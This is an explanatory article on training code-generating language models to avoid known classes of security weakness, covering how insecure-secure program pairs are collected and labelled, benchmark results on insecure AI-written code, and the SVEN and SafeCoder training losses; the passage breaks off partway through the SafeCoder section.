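# Training code models against classes of security weakness with insecure programs as negative examples

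## What does it mean to train a code model against a class of vulnerability?

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. These programs often do everything the user asked for but still contain flaws that an attacker can exploit. Training a code model against a class of vulnerability means making it less likely to write one known type of security flaw, such as a database query that an outsider can alter by typing certain characters into a login form. Developers can use insecure programs as negative examples, which means training the model to be less likely to write code like them.

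A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the program's owner never meant to allow, such as reading other people's records or running commands on the server. Such flaws rarely interfere with ordinary use. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles normal archives correctly but can write files outside its own directory when given a specially crafted one.

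### Naming weaknesses and finding them

The standard list of flaw types is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which text from a user ends up as part of a database command. CWE-79 is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. The entries form a hierarchy, and both of these fall under CWE-74, the general entry for injection, in which a program passes outside input to another component without first making it harmless. Research on code models normally treats each CWE number as one weakness class, so training against SQL injection means training on examples labelled CWE-89. Depending on their places in the hierarchy, two classes can be closely related or have almost nothing in common.

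A static analyser looks for weaknesses in source code without running it. Research in this area often uses GitHub's CodeQL, which runs queries that each describe one type of flaw. A query for SQL injection follows text from the point where it enters the program and reports any path on which it reaches a database command unchecked. An analyser can check thousands of programs without anyone installing or starting them, so it is useful for labelling training examples and for grading the code a trained model writes. It also makes mistakes because, as Wu and colleagues note, static analysers match patterns and do not observe behaviour. The alternative, which takes more work, is to run the program and attack it with what is called an exploit.

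### What training changes in the model

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word, a number or a bracket. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole program is the product of these steps:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens, and the bar means "given". To produce a program, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. For some flaws, security therefore depends on whether the software draws a safe or an unsafe continuation at a few points in the text. For others, such as a missing permission check, it depends on whether the model writes certain lines at all.

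Training changes these probabilities by changing the numbers inside the model. Supervised fine-tuning takes a request and an answer and raises the probability of that answer, token by token. Preference optimisation takes two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning has the model write several answers, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Plain supervised fine-tuning can't learn from a bad answer unless an extra term is added to its formula.

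### Two functions that differ in one number

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero et al., 2024) introduced a training method called SafeCoder and illustrated its data with two versions of a short Python function that generates an RSA key. RSA is a widely used encryption scheme that relies on a large number being hard to factor, and the key's length in bits sets the size of that number. The secure version calls `RSA.generate(bits=2048)`, the insecure version calls `RSA.generate(bits=1024)`, and the rest of the code is identical. Both return a key that encrypts and decrypts messages properly, but the 1024-bit key is shorter than the recommended minimum of 2048 bits, a weakness classified as CWE-326, inadequate encryption strength.

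The 1024-bit function is a negative example, an insecure program used in training to make the model less likely to write code like it. The two functions together are a secure-insecure pair, meaning two programs that do the same job, one with a weakness and one without it. From the insecure function alone, a training procedure cannot determine whether the fault lies in the choice of library, the function's name or the key length. Comparing the two versions leaves only the key length. The programs in most real pairs differ more than these two do. In SafeCoder's data, which He and colleagues gathered from public bug fixes on GitHub and filtered with CodeQL, the differences cover about 9% of a program's tokens on average.

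Suppose that after writing `bits=`, the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.6 and 1024 a probability of 0.3, and that each number is a single token. Supervised fine-tuning on the secure function raises the probability of 2048. Since the probabilities must sum to one, all the alternatives become less likely together, including both 1024 and secure values such as 4096. Using the insecure function as a negative example lowers the probability of 1024 in particular. Whether this makes a difference in practice has to be tested, because training on the secure function already makes 1024 less likely.

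Now suppose that the training data contain pairs for CWE-326 but none for CWE-89, SQL injection. SQL injection is then a held-out class, which the researchers use only for testing. The CWE-326 pairs teach the model to use longer keys and show it nothing about database queries, so any improvement in its queries has to come from something more general than the examples themselves. How well the test isolates this effect depends on how the researchers define an unseen class. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts a weakness as unseen when its exact CWE number is missing from the training data. By that rule CWE-434, the upload of dangerous files, is unseen, although the paper describes it as similar to CWE-22, path traversal, which the model was trained on.

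### Why ordinary training leaves the flaw in place

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, rewards the model for correctly predicting existing text. For a code model, much of that text is public code, and the objective does not distinguish safe code from code that is merely common. He and colleagues adapted the RSA pair from a real change to a public repository. Before the maintainers changed the key size from 1024 bits, pretraining on that code would have rewarded a model for predicting 1024.

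Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, and developers often judge the result with functional tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. Both versions of the RSA function pass a test that checks for a usable key. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026), a post for the security company Endor Labs, makes the general point that broken features show up in failed tests and user complaints, while working code with a vulnerability produces no error until somebody exploits it. The early evidence fits this account. In 2024, He and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models, including one tuned on general code changes, and found that they wrote secure code only around 60% of the time.

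Users can't always get secure code just by asking for it. In an example from *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), QwQ 32B, an open model that reasons in text before it answers, had to write a function that builds a welcome message with the user's name for display on a web page. The model inserted the name unchanged, which allows cross-site scripting. When the prompt also included an instruction to write secure code, the model considered security in its reasoning but only stripped the spaces around the name, when it should have escaped the characters that a browser would read as code. Security instructions can also worsen performance on ordinary programming problems, where they lowered the scores of two OpenAI reasoning models, o4-mini and o3, by 4.1% and 6.2%.

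Newer agents fail in a similar way. A coding agent is a model with tools for reading and editing a project's files and running commands. *SecureVibe* compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on tasks for which both had produced working code. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for security requirements that the task left unstated. The gap in security tended to be wider on tasks where the models differed more in security planning or protective code. This correlation between two models cannot establish the cause, but it is what one would expect from training that rewards passing the visible tests.

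### How often strong models write working but insecure code

Studies report security with two fractions that are easy to confuse. The secure share is the proportion of counted programs that are secure, where some studies count every program that parses and others only those that work. The secure-and-correct rate is the proportion of all attempts that both work and are secure. In one run in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 26 of 28 programs worked and no exploit succeeded against 17 of those, giving a secure share of 65% among working programs and a secure-and-correct rate of 61%. In another run, which used a different web framework and supplied security requirements to an agent, only 19 programs worked and 16 of them resisted the exploits. The secure share was higher, at 84%, but the secure-and-correct rate was slightly lower, at 57%. A method that makes a model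 write fewer working programs can therefore still have a high secure share. Wu and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test.

Most of the recent results come from a handful of benchmarks:

- CWEval has 119 short tasks in several programming languages and tests each program for both function and security.
- BaxBench asks for the server side of a web application, in 392 tasks, and attacks the result with exploits.
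- SusVibes takes a feature that once had a vulnerability out of a real Python project and asks an agent to write it again, then applies security tests that the agent cannot see.

The most quoted figure is still from 2021, when Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the security-relevant completions from GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool, were vulnerable. Later models can do far more, but they still fail often. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues reported that the best model of the time, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of the applications to work, and that across models the researchers' exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026), the paper behind SusVibes, Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 57% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 11.8%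 of tasks. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem.

Endor Labs reruns an adapted version of SusVibes whenever a new model comes out. Agents are now getting better at writing safe code as well as working code, whereas in April 2026 Compagna reported improvement only in working code. By June the best secure-and-correct rate in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0%, and in September Compagna (2026) published the figures below in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last column is the second divided by the first.

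| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |

So more than half of even the strongest models' working programs were insecure, although the prompt asked the agents to follow good security practice. Small gaps in the table mean little, because Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* puts the uncertainty of such scores at 2 to 3 percentage points. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), which the same company posted on the same day, gives Fable 5.1 a rate of 37.4%. Endor Labs also sells security tools for AI-written code, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

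In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 vulnerability scenarios. The task descriptions didn't mention security. The agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both correct and secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Even if the agent with the highest secure-and-correct rate also had the lowest rate of working code, only about 34% of its working programs would be secure. So for every agent, at least about two in three working programs failed a security test.

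These rates come from places where programmers have made mistakes before. SusVibes builds its tasks from past vulnerabilities, and Wu and colleagues drew many of theirs from the hardest public cases they could find. Other tests give milder results. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% across models, which has barely changed over successive editions, with GPT-5.5 at 68%. Agents probably write insecure programs less often overall than the SusVibes figures suggest, but none of these benchmarks measures the overall rate.

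## Where do the insecure programs come from, and can their labels be trusted?

To train a model to avoid SQL injection, developers need programs that contain it, and many methods also require a secure version of each program. Developers can collect mistakes that programmers later fixed, or they can have a language model write flawed code on purpose. In both cases, every program must be labelled as containing the weakness or not. Wrong labels push the model away from harmless code, or towards code that an attacker can still exploit.

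### Mining fixes from public code

Programmers save changes to a project in commits. Each commit records one change, with a short message describing it. A commit that repairs a vulnerability therefore gives researchers an insecure program (the version before) and a secure one (the version after). GitHub hosts an enormous number of commits, and very few of them are security fixes. He and colleagues searched more than 145 million to build SafeCoder's data:

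1. They kept commits whose messages contained keywords for a particular CWE, and dropped any that changed more than 40 lines or more than 2 files, since big changes usually include new features or general tidying. About 150,000 commits remained.
2. They ran CodeQL on the project as it stood before and after each commit. This worked for only about 25,000 of them, mostly because the other projects depended on libraries that the researchers' setup couldn't find.
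3. They accepted a commit as a fix if CodeQL reported the weakness before the change and no longer reported it afterwards. That left 1,211 fixes, or 4.9% of the commits that CodeQL had managed to analyse.
4. They took the functions that each fix had changed, and labelled the old version insecure and the new one secure. GPT-4 then wrote an instruction describing what both versions do, without mentioning security.
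5. Two CWEs dominated the results, so they rebalanced and cleaned the set. They ended up with 465 pairs in 23 CWEs and six programming languages.

That is about one pair for every 310,000 commits. Real security fixes must be more common, because the procedure misses any fix that has a vague message or is bundled with a lot of other work. Failures in step 2 alone removed five out of six candidates.

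CodeQL's check makes these labels more reliable than keywords alone would, but it applies to the whole project rather than to each function. If a commit repairs a database query in one function and renames a variable in another, the old versions of both functions are labeled insecure. The 40-line limit makes such cases rarer. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) reports that He and colleagues also removed wrongly collected examples by hand in the last step.

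### How often the labels are wrong

The makers of many larger data sets don't use an analyser. They find a commit that fixes a known vulnerability and assume that every function it changed was vulnerable before and secure after. The literature review *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021) notes that a fix often includes other changes or forms a small part of a much larger commit. The records behind these data sets also cover only reported vulnerabilities, and researchers treat all remaining code as safe. The "secure" half of a pair can therefore contain a second flaw that nobody has found yet.

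*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) measured how often "vulnerable" labels are correct. Two of its authors, each with two to five years of experience in software security, independently examined samples of code with that label. The labels were correct for 80% of the samples from Devign, 54.3% of those from Big-Vul (a widely used set of C and C++ fixes), and only 28.6% of those from D2A. All the sampled labels were correct in Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs. The standard was fairly lenient, since the two researchers checked only whether the code had anything to do with the reported vulnerability, not whether anyone could exploit it.

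Using a static analyser doesn't guarantee good labels, since D2A's poor labels come from an analyser's warnings. But when Li and colleagues checked 291 model-written programs that CodeQL had passed as secure, they judged all of them secure. Those programs were short answers to test prompts, which are much easier to judge than a function from a large C project.

The alternative is to read the commits, as *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) did for SVEN, the predecessor of SafeCoder. The paper started from three existing collections: CrossVul and Big-Vul, which draw on public vulnerability records, and VUDENC, which comes from a keyword search of GitHub. One VUDENC commit was labelled "path traversal fix" because its message contained words such as "path" and "fix", but it only renamed a directory. Other commits mixed a real fix with unrelated tidying. Some correctly labelled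 commits were of little use for training, such as a repair to the network tool tcpdump that relied on a command found only in tcpdump.

He and Vechev kept 803 pairs in nine weakness classes. They also trained a version of SVEN on about 19 times as many unchecked pairs from the same collections, and it did worse at both security and writing working code. This is good evidence that careful selection can matter more than quantity. It may overstate the case for small data sets, though, because SVEN trains only a small add-on, about 0.1% of the model's size, which needs little data. This care also limited coverage, because He and Vechev only included classes for which they could find more than 40 usable fixes.

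### Whole files, functions or single lines

A typical fix changes a few lines in a file that may have hundreds, so researchers have to decide how much of the surrounding code to include in the training example. If they include too much, the model trains mostly on code unrelated to the flaw, while too little leaves out the context needed to learn what the fix is for.

Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, tested this with four versions of the same 4,900 fixes from 580 open-source C and C++ projects. The first version contained every changed file in full, the second only the functions with changed lines, the third only the nearest blocks enclosing those lines, such as the body of a loop, and the fourth only the changed lines. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, CodeGen2 and CodeLlama, on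 the fixed code without showing them the insecure code. Each model then wrote 780 programs in C and 780 in C++, and CodeQL checked the ones that compiled.

The table shows two of the eight combinations of model, language and training method. The percentage is the secure share of the programs that compiled, and the number in brackets is how many of the 780 attempts compiled and were secure. Both columns show results from LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged.

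| Training data | Number of items | CodeGen2, writing C | CodeLlama, writing C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.0% (403) | 59.7% (384) |
| Files | 14,622 | 58.8% (416) | 61.4% (369) |
| Functions | 32,244 | 60.1% (418) | 65.1% (343) |
| Blocks | 79,464 | 62.4% (444) | 61.7% (356) |
| Lines | 1,240,407 | 59.1% (405) | 59.4% (318) |

Of the four versions, blocks gave the highest secure share in four of the eight combinations, and functions did in two. The gains were small, and in one combination the untrained model had a higher secure share than all four.

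In the right-hand column, training on functions raised CodeLlama's secure share by more than five points, but the model produced 41 fewer secure programs than before because far more of its attempts failed to compile. Li and colleagues found that undeclared names were the most common cause of failures like these. Training on excerpts may encourage this, since an excerpt often uses names that its original file declares elsewhere. That can't be the whole explanation, because CodeLlama also compiled less often after training on whole files.

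SVEN and SafeCoder train on whole functions, with a loss mask that restricts training to the tokens the fix changed. This gives some of the benefit of smaller excerpts while still letting the model read the rest of the function.

### Having a language model write the flaws

Public code has few usable examples of most weaknesses, but a language model can write as many as a developer wants to pay for. For Secure-Instruct, Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two different ways, using MITRE's pages on 44 CWEs, which describe each weakness and usually give a short example.

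In the vulnerable-first version, each model wrote ten flawed programs for each of 78 combinations of CWE and programming language, or 1,560 in total. Li and colleagues kept only the 475 programs that both CodeQL and a second analyser, SonarQube, flagged as vulnerable. The models then wrote five fixes for each of these programs, and the analysers checked the fixes. After anything too similar to the test questions was removed, 856 pairs remained, covering 25 of the 44 CWEs. Because there are more pairs than confirmed insecure programs, many pairs must share an insecure program with another pair.

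In the secure-first version, the models wrote secure code straight away, and the researchers kept it if neither analyser found a problem. This produced 15,600 programs across all 44 CWEs for about $224. This test is much easier to pass, partly because a program can be free of SQL injection by never using a database. Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a C file that contains only print statements. It has no vulnerabilities, but a model can't learn anything about secure coding from it. This problem hardly arises in the vulnerable-first version, because the flawed program shows that the task gives the model a chance to make the mistake.

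Models trained on the secure-first data did better in the main test. CodeLlama-7B, for example, reached a secure share of 69.8%, against 64.4% with the vulnerable-first data and 47.6% before training. But the secure-first set was 18 times larger. When Li and colleagues cut it down to 865 programs, the two approaches came out about level:

| Model | Vulnerable-first | Secure-first, same size |
|---|---|---|
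| CodeLlama-7B | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| CodeGen2-7B | 49.0% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| StarCoder-1B | 63.4% | 66.2% |

Secure-first did better because it gave the researchers more data for the same effort, and there is no sign that the order itself matters. The comparison is also confounded, because the smaller secure-first set still covered all 78 combinations, twice as many as the other set, and only the models trained on pairs were penalized for insecure code.

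### Repairing flawed code

Developers can also start with existing insecure code and repair it automatically. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, took 37,540 C files from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems. CodeQL had found at least one of seven weaknesses in each file. The researchers wrote rules that patch each weakness in a standard way. One rule, for instance, adds a check that a request for memory succeeded, and another replaces a text-copying function that doesn't account for the size of its destination with one that does. CodeQL's count of flaws fell by 95%, from 129,441 to 6,122. The researchers discarded the 3,565 files that still had problems and trained on the rest. They note that CodeQL can't rule out that a repair introduced a new defect.

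Rules like these are easy to apply and change very little else in the program, so they could produce excellent pairs of insecure and repaired programs, although Chae and colleagues trained only on the repaired versions. They work for flaws that have a standard local fix. For more complicated flaws, a language model usually writes the repair and an analyser checks it. Hajipour and colleagues' HexaCoder (2024) takes this approach. Li and colleagues describe it as using CodeQL to guide the creation of secure training examples.

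*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes DiSCo, a set of 9,987 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs that GPT-4o wrote. When simply asked for such pairs, GPT-4o kept returning easy examples of the most common weaknesses. The researchers therefore listed 534 specific security issues, taken from MITRE's website and the manuals of two analysers, CodeQL and Bandit. They combined these with 75 Python libraries that programmers often use unsafely, and put a different combination into each prompt. GPT-4o returned a task, an insecure program with an explanation of the flaw, and a secure program with an explanation of the fix. The training data includes these explanations, so the trained model learns to reason about the likely weakness before it writes code.

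Even with this much guidance, 37.4% of GPT-4o's "secure" programs contained a security issue. Sometimes it had failed to fix the original flaw, and sometimes the program had a different one. The researchers sent the analysers' reports back to GPT-4o and asked it to try again, which reduced the figure to 12.7%. They then trained StarCoder2-7B on several versions of the data:

| Version of the data | "Secure" programs with an issue | Insecure programs after training | Ordinary coding tasks solved |
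|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One round of repair | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One round, faulty pairs removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three rounds of repair | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

Before this training, 56.3% of the model's programs were insecure. Training on the unrepaired data reduced this to 30.7%, so even very noisy labels helped. One round of repair helped much more. Beyond that, cleaner labels made no real difference, and two more rounds of repair slightly hurt the model's ordinary coding because GPT-4o had started to produce needlessly complicated programs. Training seems to tolerate an error rate of around one in eight. However, this result is for one model, and the same two analysers cleaned the data and graded the outcome, so a flaw that neither can detect would not appear in the table.

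### Provoking the model's own mistakes

The programs described so far all come from sources other than the model in training, so they may contain mistakes this model would never make and omit ones it makes all the time. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *PROSEC*, add that commits are a poor place to look for mistakes, because programmers avoid most insecure practices before they save their work. Their method, ProSec, gets both programs in each pair from the model it will train. Researchers call these on-policy examples.

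It's hard to get the model to make enough mistakes. Only about 0.7% of requests in an ordinary set of coding tasks led to code with a known weakness, since many weaknesses can only occur in particular kinds of program. Cross-site scripting, for example, requires a web page. ProSec therefore rewrites ordinary tasks so that a weakness becomes possible. One task asked for a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a text. The new version asks for a web application that does this and displays the result next to the user's text. The request doesn't mention security, but carelessly written code will put the user's text on the page unchecked, which allows cross-site scripting.

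Xu and colleagues had a separate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, write 10,000 of these tasks for each CWE and kept the 2,000 most varied, for about $5 per CWE. The target model then answers each task several times, and a static analyser picks out the insecure answers. The researchers give these back to the target model, name the weakness and ask for a repair, which the analyser checks. This yields pairs of insecure and repaired programs only if the target model can fix a flaw once told about it. Models often can, even when they didn't avoid the flaw in the first place. The researchers also discard programs with syntax errors, near-duplicates, and answers in which the model skipped part of the code with a remark that it "remains unchanged".

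The rewritten tasks produced about 309 insecure programs for each combination of language and CWE, compared with 12 for the ordinary tasks. The final data set was about seven times the size of SafeCoder's.

Xu and colleagues compared the SafeCoder and ProSec data sets by training the same model on each with the same method. Before training, 40.8% of the model's programs were vulnerable. SafeCoder's data reduced this to 33.1%, and ProSec's to 25.0%. Training on a random sample of ProSec's data no larger than SafeCoder's reduced it to 28.9%, so about half of ProSec's advantage came from its size and the rest from its examples. ProSec's examples may be better because they are the model's own mistakes, but the experiment can't confirm this because the data sets also differ in their tasks and labels.

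ProSec also includes pairs in which the secure program is the rejected answer. If a function that cleans up user input appears only in the preferred answers, the model may start to use it everywhere, even in a program that just prints text on the user's own screen. For the ordinary tasks, Xu and colleagues therefore paired the model's normal answer, as the preferred one, with the security-minded program from the rewritten task.

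### Realism, and what else differs within a pair

Programs taken from real fixes have the advantage of containing mistakes that programmers actually made, along with the surrounding code. In SVEN's data, functions with an SQL injection flaw average only 18 lines, but those with memory errors such as reading or writing outside a buffer average nearly 200. The programs in Secure-Instruct average about 50 lines and are meant to be easy to understand. The DiSCo paper acknowledges that its programs may not resemble real source code. ProSec's programs are also artificial, but for training a model it probably matters more that they resemble what the model will write than what people have written.

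The two versions in a pair should also differ only in security. Small human fixes meet this standard better than a language model's rewrites, which may rename things, reorganise the program or change what it does. The errors in GPT-4o's raw output for DiSCo included pairs whose two versions did different things. None of these pipelines runs both versions on the same inputs to check that they behave alike, so they could miss a repair that stops an analyser's warning in the simplest way, by removing the feature that caused it. For example, a repaired program that no longer accepts uploads can't have an upload vulnerability, but a model trained on such pairs would learn to leave features out.

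### Common and rare classes

The data sets vary widely in how many weakness classes they cover and how many examples they have for each. The last column is an average, which hides large differences between classes.

| Data set | Pairs | Classes | Languages | Pairs per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 803 | 9 | Python, C/C++ | 89 |
| SafeCoder (new pairs only) | 465 | 23 | 6 | 20 |
| Secure-Instruct, vulnerable-first | 856 | 25 | 6 | 34 |
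| DiSCo | 9,987 | 431 | Python | 23 |

The range of weakness classes in the training pairs has a large effect on results. He et al. trained SafeCoder on SVEN's 803 pairs and 465 of their own, for a total of 1,268 pairs in 25 classes. When they left out their own pairs, the share of generated code that was secure fell from 92.1% to 74.1% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 69.2% for Phi-2. The models did badly on the classes that SVEN's pairs don't include.

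Most examples in a data set tend to belong to a few classes of weakness. Li and colleagues counted 71 examples of cross-site scripting in SafeCoder's collection but only one of CWE-732, which covers files and other resources with overly generous access permissions. Plain random sampling would carry this imbalance into training.

He and colleagues dealt with this by oversampling the rare classes. They treated each combination of CWE and language as its own class, and if a class had fewer than k examples, they duplicated randomly chosen ones until it had k. With k set to 20, a class with one example grows to 20 identical copies and a class with 71 stays as it is, so the ratio between them falls from 71 to 1 to less than 4 to 1.

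To choose k, they trained StarCoder-1B five times at each of several settings. Higher values raised the average secure share and made the results more consistent between runs, but going above 20 helped little. They used 20 for the coding models and 40 for the general-purpose ones, which did better with the higher value. Oversampling gives a rare class more weight in training but doesn't add variety, so twenty copies of one permissions bug still show the model only one way to get permissions wrong. Synthetic data can supply different examples, provided that a language model can write the flaw convincingly and an analyser can confirm it.

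### Weaknesses that an analyser cannot label

Analysers are best at finding weaknesses that leave a recognisable pattern in the code, such as memory that a program requests and never releases. Missing authorisation (CWE-862) is harder to detect. Suppose a web application displays an invoice when a user enters its number. If customers should see only their own invoices, the program needs to check who is asking. If the application is an internal tool for the accounts department, the same code may be fine. The code often doesn't show which case applies, because only the people who run the business know the rule. An analyser can search for the permission checks that a particular web framework normally uses, but it can't determine who should have access.

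Missing authorisation will therefore be scarce in any data set that requires an analyser's confirmation, however often programmers make the mistake. SafeCoder accepts a fix only if CodeQL reported the flaw beforehand, and ProSec uses only the mistakes that its analyser detects. DiSCo covers far more classes because it prompts GPT-4o for them by name, but when neither of its analysers has a rule for a class, the label depends on GPT-4o alone. To label such programs reliably, someone who knows the application's rules has to read the code, or write a test that logs in as one customer and requests another customer's invoice.

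## How can supervised fine-tuning learn from insecure code?

Supervised fine-tuning makes the programs in its training data more likely by reducing a number called the loss, which for a program x is

L = −log P(x₁) − log P(x₂ | x₁) − log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss by raising the probability of each token in the training programs, so simply adding insecure programs to the data makes the model more likely to write insecure code. To use these programs as negative examples, developers can label them as insecure, so that the model learns to write such code only under that label, or add a second loss that falls when unwanted tokens become less likely.

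One way to use insecure code is to fine-tune a copy of the model on it, record how the weights changed, and subtract that change from the original model. In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary fine-tuning produces a change worth subtracting. They trained copies of six models on the secure halves of SVEN's pairs and other copies on the insecure halves, then measured the cosine similarity of the two changes (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). It ranged from 0.33 to 0.77. The changes were similar because the two halves of a pair are mostly the same program, so subtracting the insecure change would also remove much of what the secure code had taught. Their own method, SecVecCoder, does subtract the insecure change, but it produces both changes with a form of preference optimisation that concentrates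 on the tokens that differ.

### Labelling the code

A model trained on labeled programs learns P(x | c), the probability of a program x given a label c that is either "secure" or "insecure". Training on an insecure program raises that program's probability only under the "insecure" label. When the model is in use, developers always set the label to "secure".

The simplest label is a comment at the top of the file. He and Vechev tried this on CodeGen-2.7B, an open code-completion model, using comments stating that the following code was secure or vulnerable. Without fine-tuning, the comments had no effect on security. After He and Vechev fine-tuned the whole model on programs with these comments, the comments still had no effect, and the model lost its ability to write working code. This is weak evidence against written labels in general, since fine-tuning a whole model on about 1,400 programs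 could cause that kind of damage with any label.

SVEN replaces the comment with a learned label. As a language model processes text, it stores a set of vectors (lists of numbers) for each token and uses them to predict later tokens. SVEN adds a short series of trained vectors, called a prefix, before those of the first token, and the model uses the prefix at every later step as if it came from earlier text. SVEN has one prefix for secure code and one for insecure code. Because the vectors don't have to correspond to actual words, training can adjust them in small steps, which is impossible with a comment.

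The model's own weights stay fixed during training. The prefixes are tiny by comparison, and training them took less than three hours even for the largest models He and Vechev used. Training needs both prefixes, but afterwards a developer can keep the secure one and delete the other.

### How SVEN trains its two prefixes

One of SVEN's training pairs consists of two versions of a Python function that prepares text for a web page. The insecure version contains the line `content = await self.content`, which the secure version replaces with `content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)`. The added call prevents cross-site scripting. The rest of the function is the same in both versions and doesn't affect security.

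SVEN's loss mask, m, is therefore 1 for tokens in the changed part of a program and 0 everywhere else. In the secure version, it marks only the characters the fix added. In insecure programs, it covers the whole changed line, because marking only the characters a fix removed would mark nothing in a function like this one, where the fix removed nothing. In He and Vechev's tests, this combination worked better than using either kind of mask for both versions, and using no mask worked worst.

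The total loss has three parts. Below, c is the program's label, ¬c is the opposite label, Σ sums over all the tokens, and every probability also depends on the preceding tokens.

L_LM = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | c)

L_CT = −Σ mₜ log [ P(xₜ | c) / ( P(xₜ | c) + P(xₜ | ¬c) ) ]

L_KL = Σ (1 − mₜ) KL( P(· | c) ‖ P(·) )

**L_LM** is the ordinary loss, computed only on the changed tokens. It trains the secure prefix to produce the call to `markupsafe.escape` and the insecure prefix to produce the line without it.

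**L_CT** is a contrastive loss that compares a token's probabilities under the two prefixes. For a secure program, it is the negative log of the probability under the secure prefix divided by the sum of both probabilities. If the model gives the token `markupsafe` a probability of 0.6 with the secure prefix and 0.2 with the insecure one, the fraction is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and the loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. If both prefixes gave it 0.6, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. For an insecure program, the probability under the insecure prefix is the numerator, so the program acts as a negative example for the secure prefix, and the loss falls as that prefix makes the insecure line less likely relative to the insecure prefix. The fraction depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same loss as 0.6 and 0.2, and SVEN still needs L_LM to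 make the secure token likely in absolute terms.

**L_KL** applies to the unchanged tokens. It measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the prefix, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Minimizing it discourages changes unrelated to security.

SVEN's loss is the sum of the three parts, with L_CT and L_KL multiplied by fixed weights. For CodeGen-2.7B, the weights were 4 for the contrastive loss and 1.6 for the KL term. A higher contrastive weight kept security high but damaged the model's ability to write working code, while a higher KL weight protected that ability but hindered the security training.

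### What SVEN achieved

He and Vechev tested the prefixes on 18 short tasks covering the nine weakness classes in the training data. For each task, the model wrote 25 programs. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that didn't compile, checked the rest with CodeQL, and repeated the procedure ten times. Without a prefix, 59.1% of the checked programs from CodeGen-2.7B were secure. The secure prefix raised that share to 92.3%, and the insecure prefix lowered it to 36.8%. The smaller and larger versions of CodeGen also started near 60%, and both exceeded 85% with the secure prefix.

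The improvement extends to flaws caused by missing code. In one task, CodeGen has to request memory in C and copy text into it. The request can fail, so a secure program checks that it succeeded before using the memory. CodeGen often left this check out, but usually included it when given the secure prefix. In one example with the prefix, it also checked whether reading the text had succeeded. Nearly all the programs were secure in the tasks on SQL injection, cross-site scripting and reading outside an array. Results got worse by 11.3% in one task, on using memory after releasing it.

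To see whether the model could still program, He and Vechev used HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems with tests. The share of problems that the three CodeGen models solved at the first attempt fell from 6.7% to 6.0%, from 14.0% to 11.7% and from 18.6% to 16.9%. The paper's description of SVEN as closely matching the original models is fair when the model has 100 attempts at each problem, but at the first attempt the middle model lost about a sixth of its score. HumanEval and the security test use different tasks, so these results can't show how many of the secure programs worked.

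### SafeCoder's two losses

SafeCoder, which He and colleagues published the following year, does without prefixes. It trains security into the model during instruction tuning, the stage of supervised fine-tuning in which a model learns to follow requests. That leaves no insecure counterpart for a contrastive loss to compare with, so SafeCoder needs a loss that works on a single model. It uses two:

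L_sec = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ), for the tokens of the secure program

L_vul = −Σ mₜ log(1 − P(xₜ)), for the tokens of the insecure program

L_sec is the usual loss with a mask. L_vul is an unlikelihood loss, which grows from 0 without limit as the probability the model gives to an unwanted token rises from 0 towards 1.

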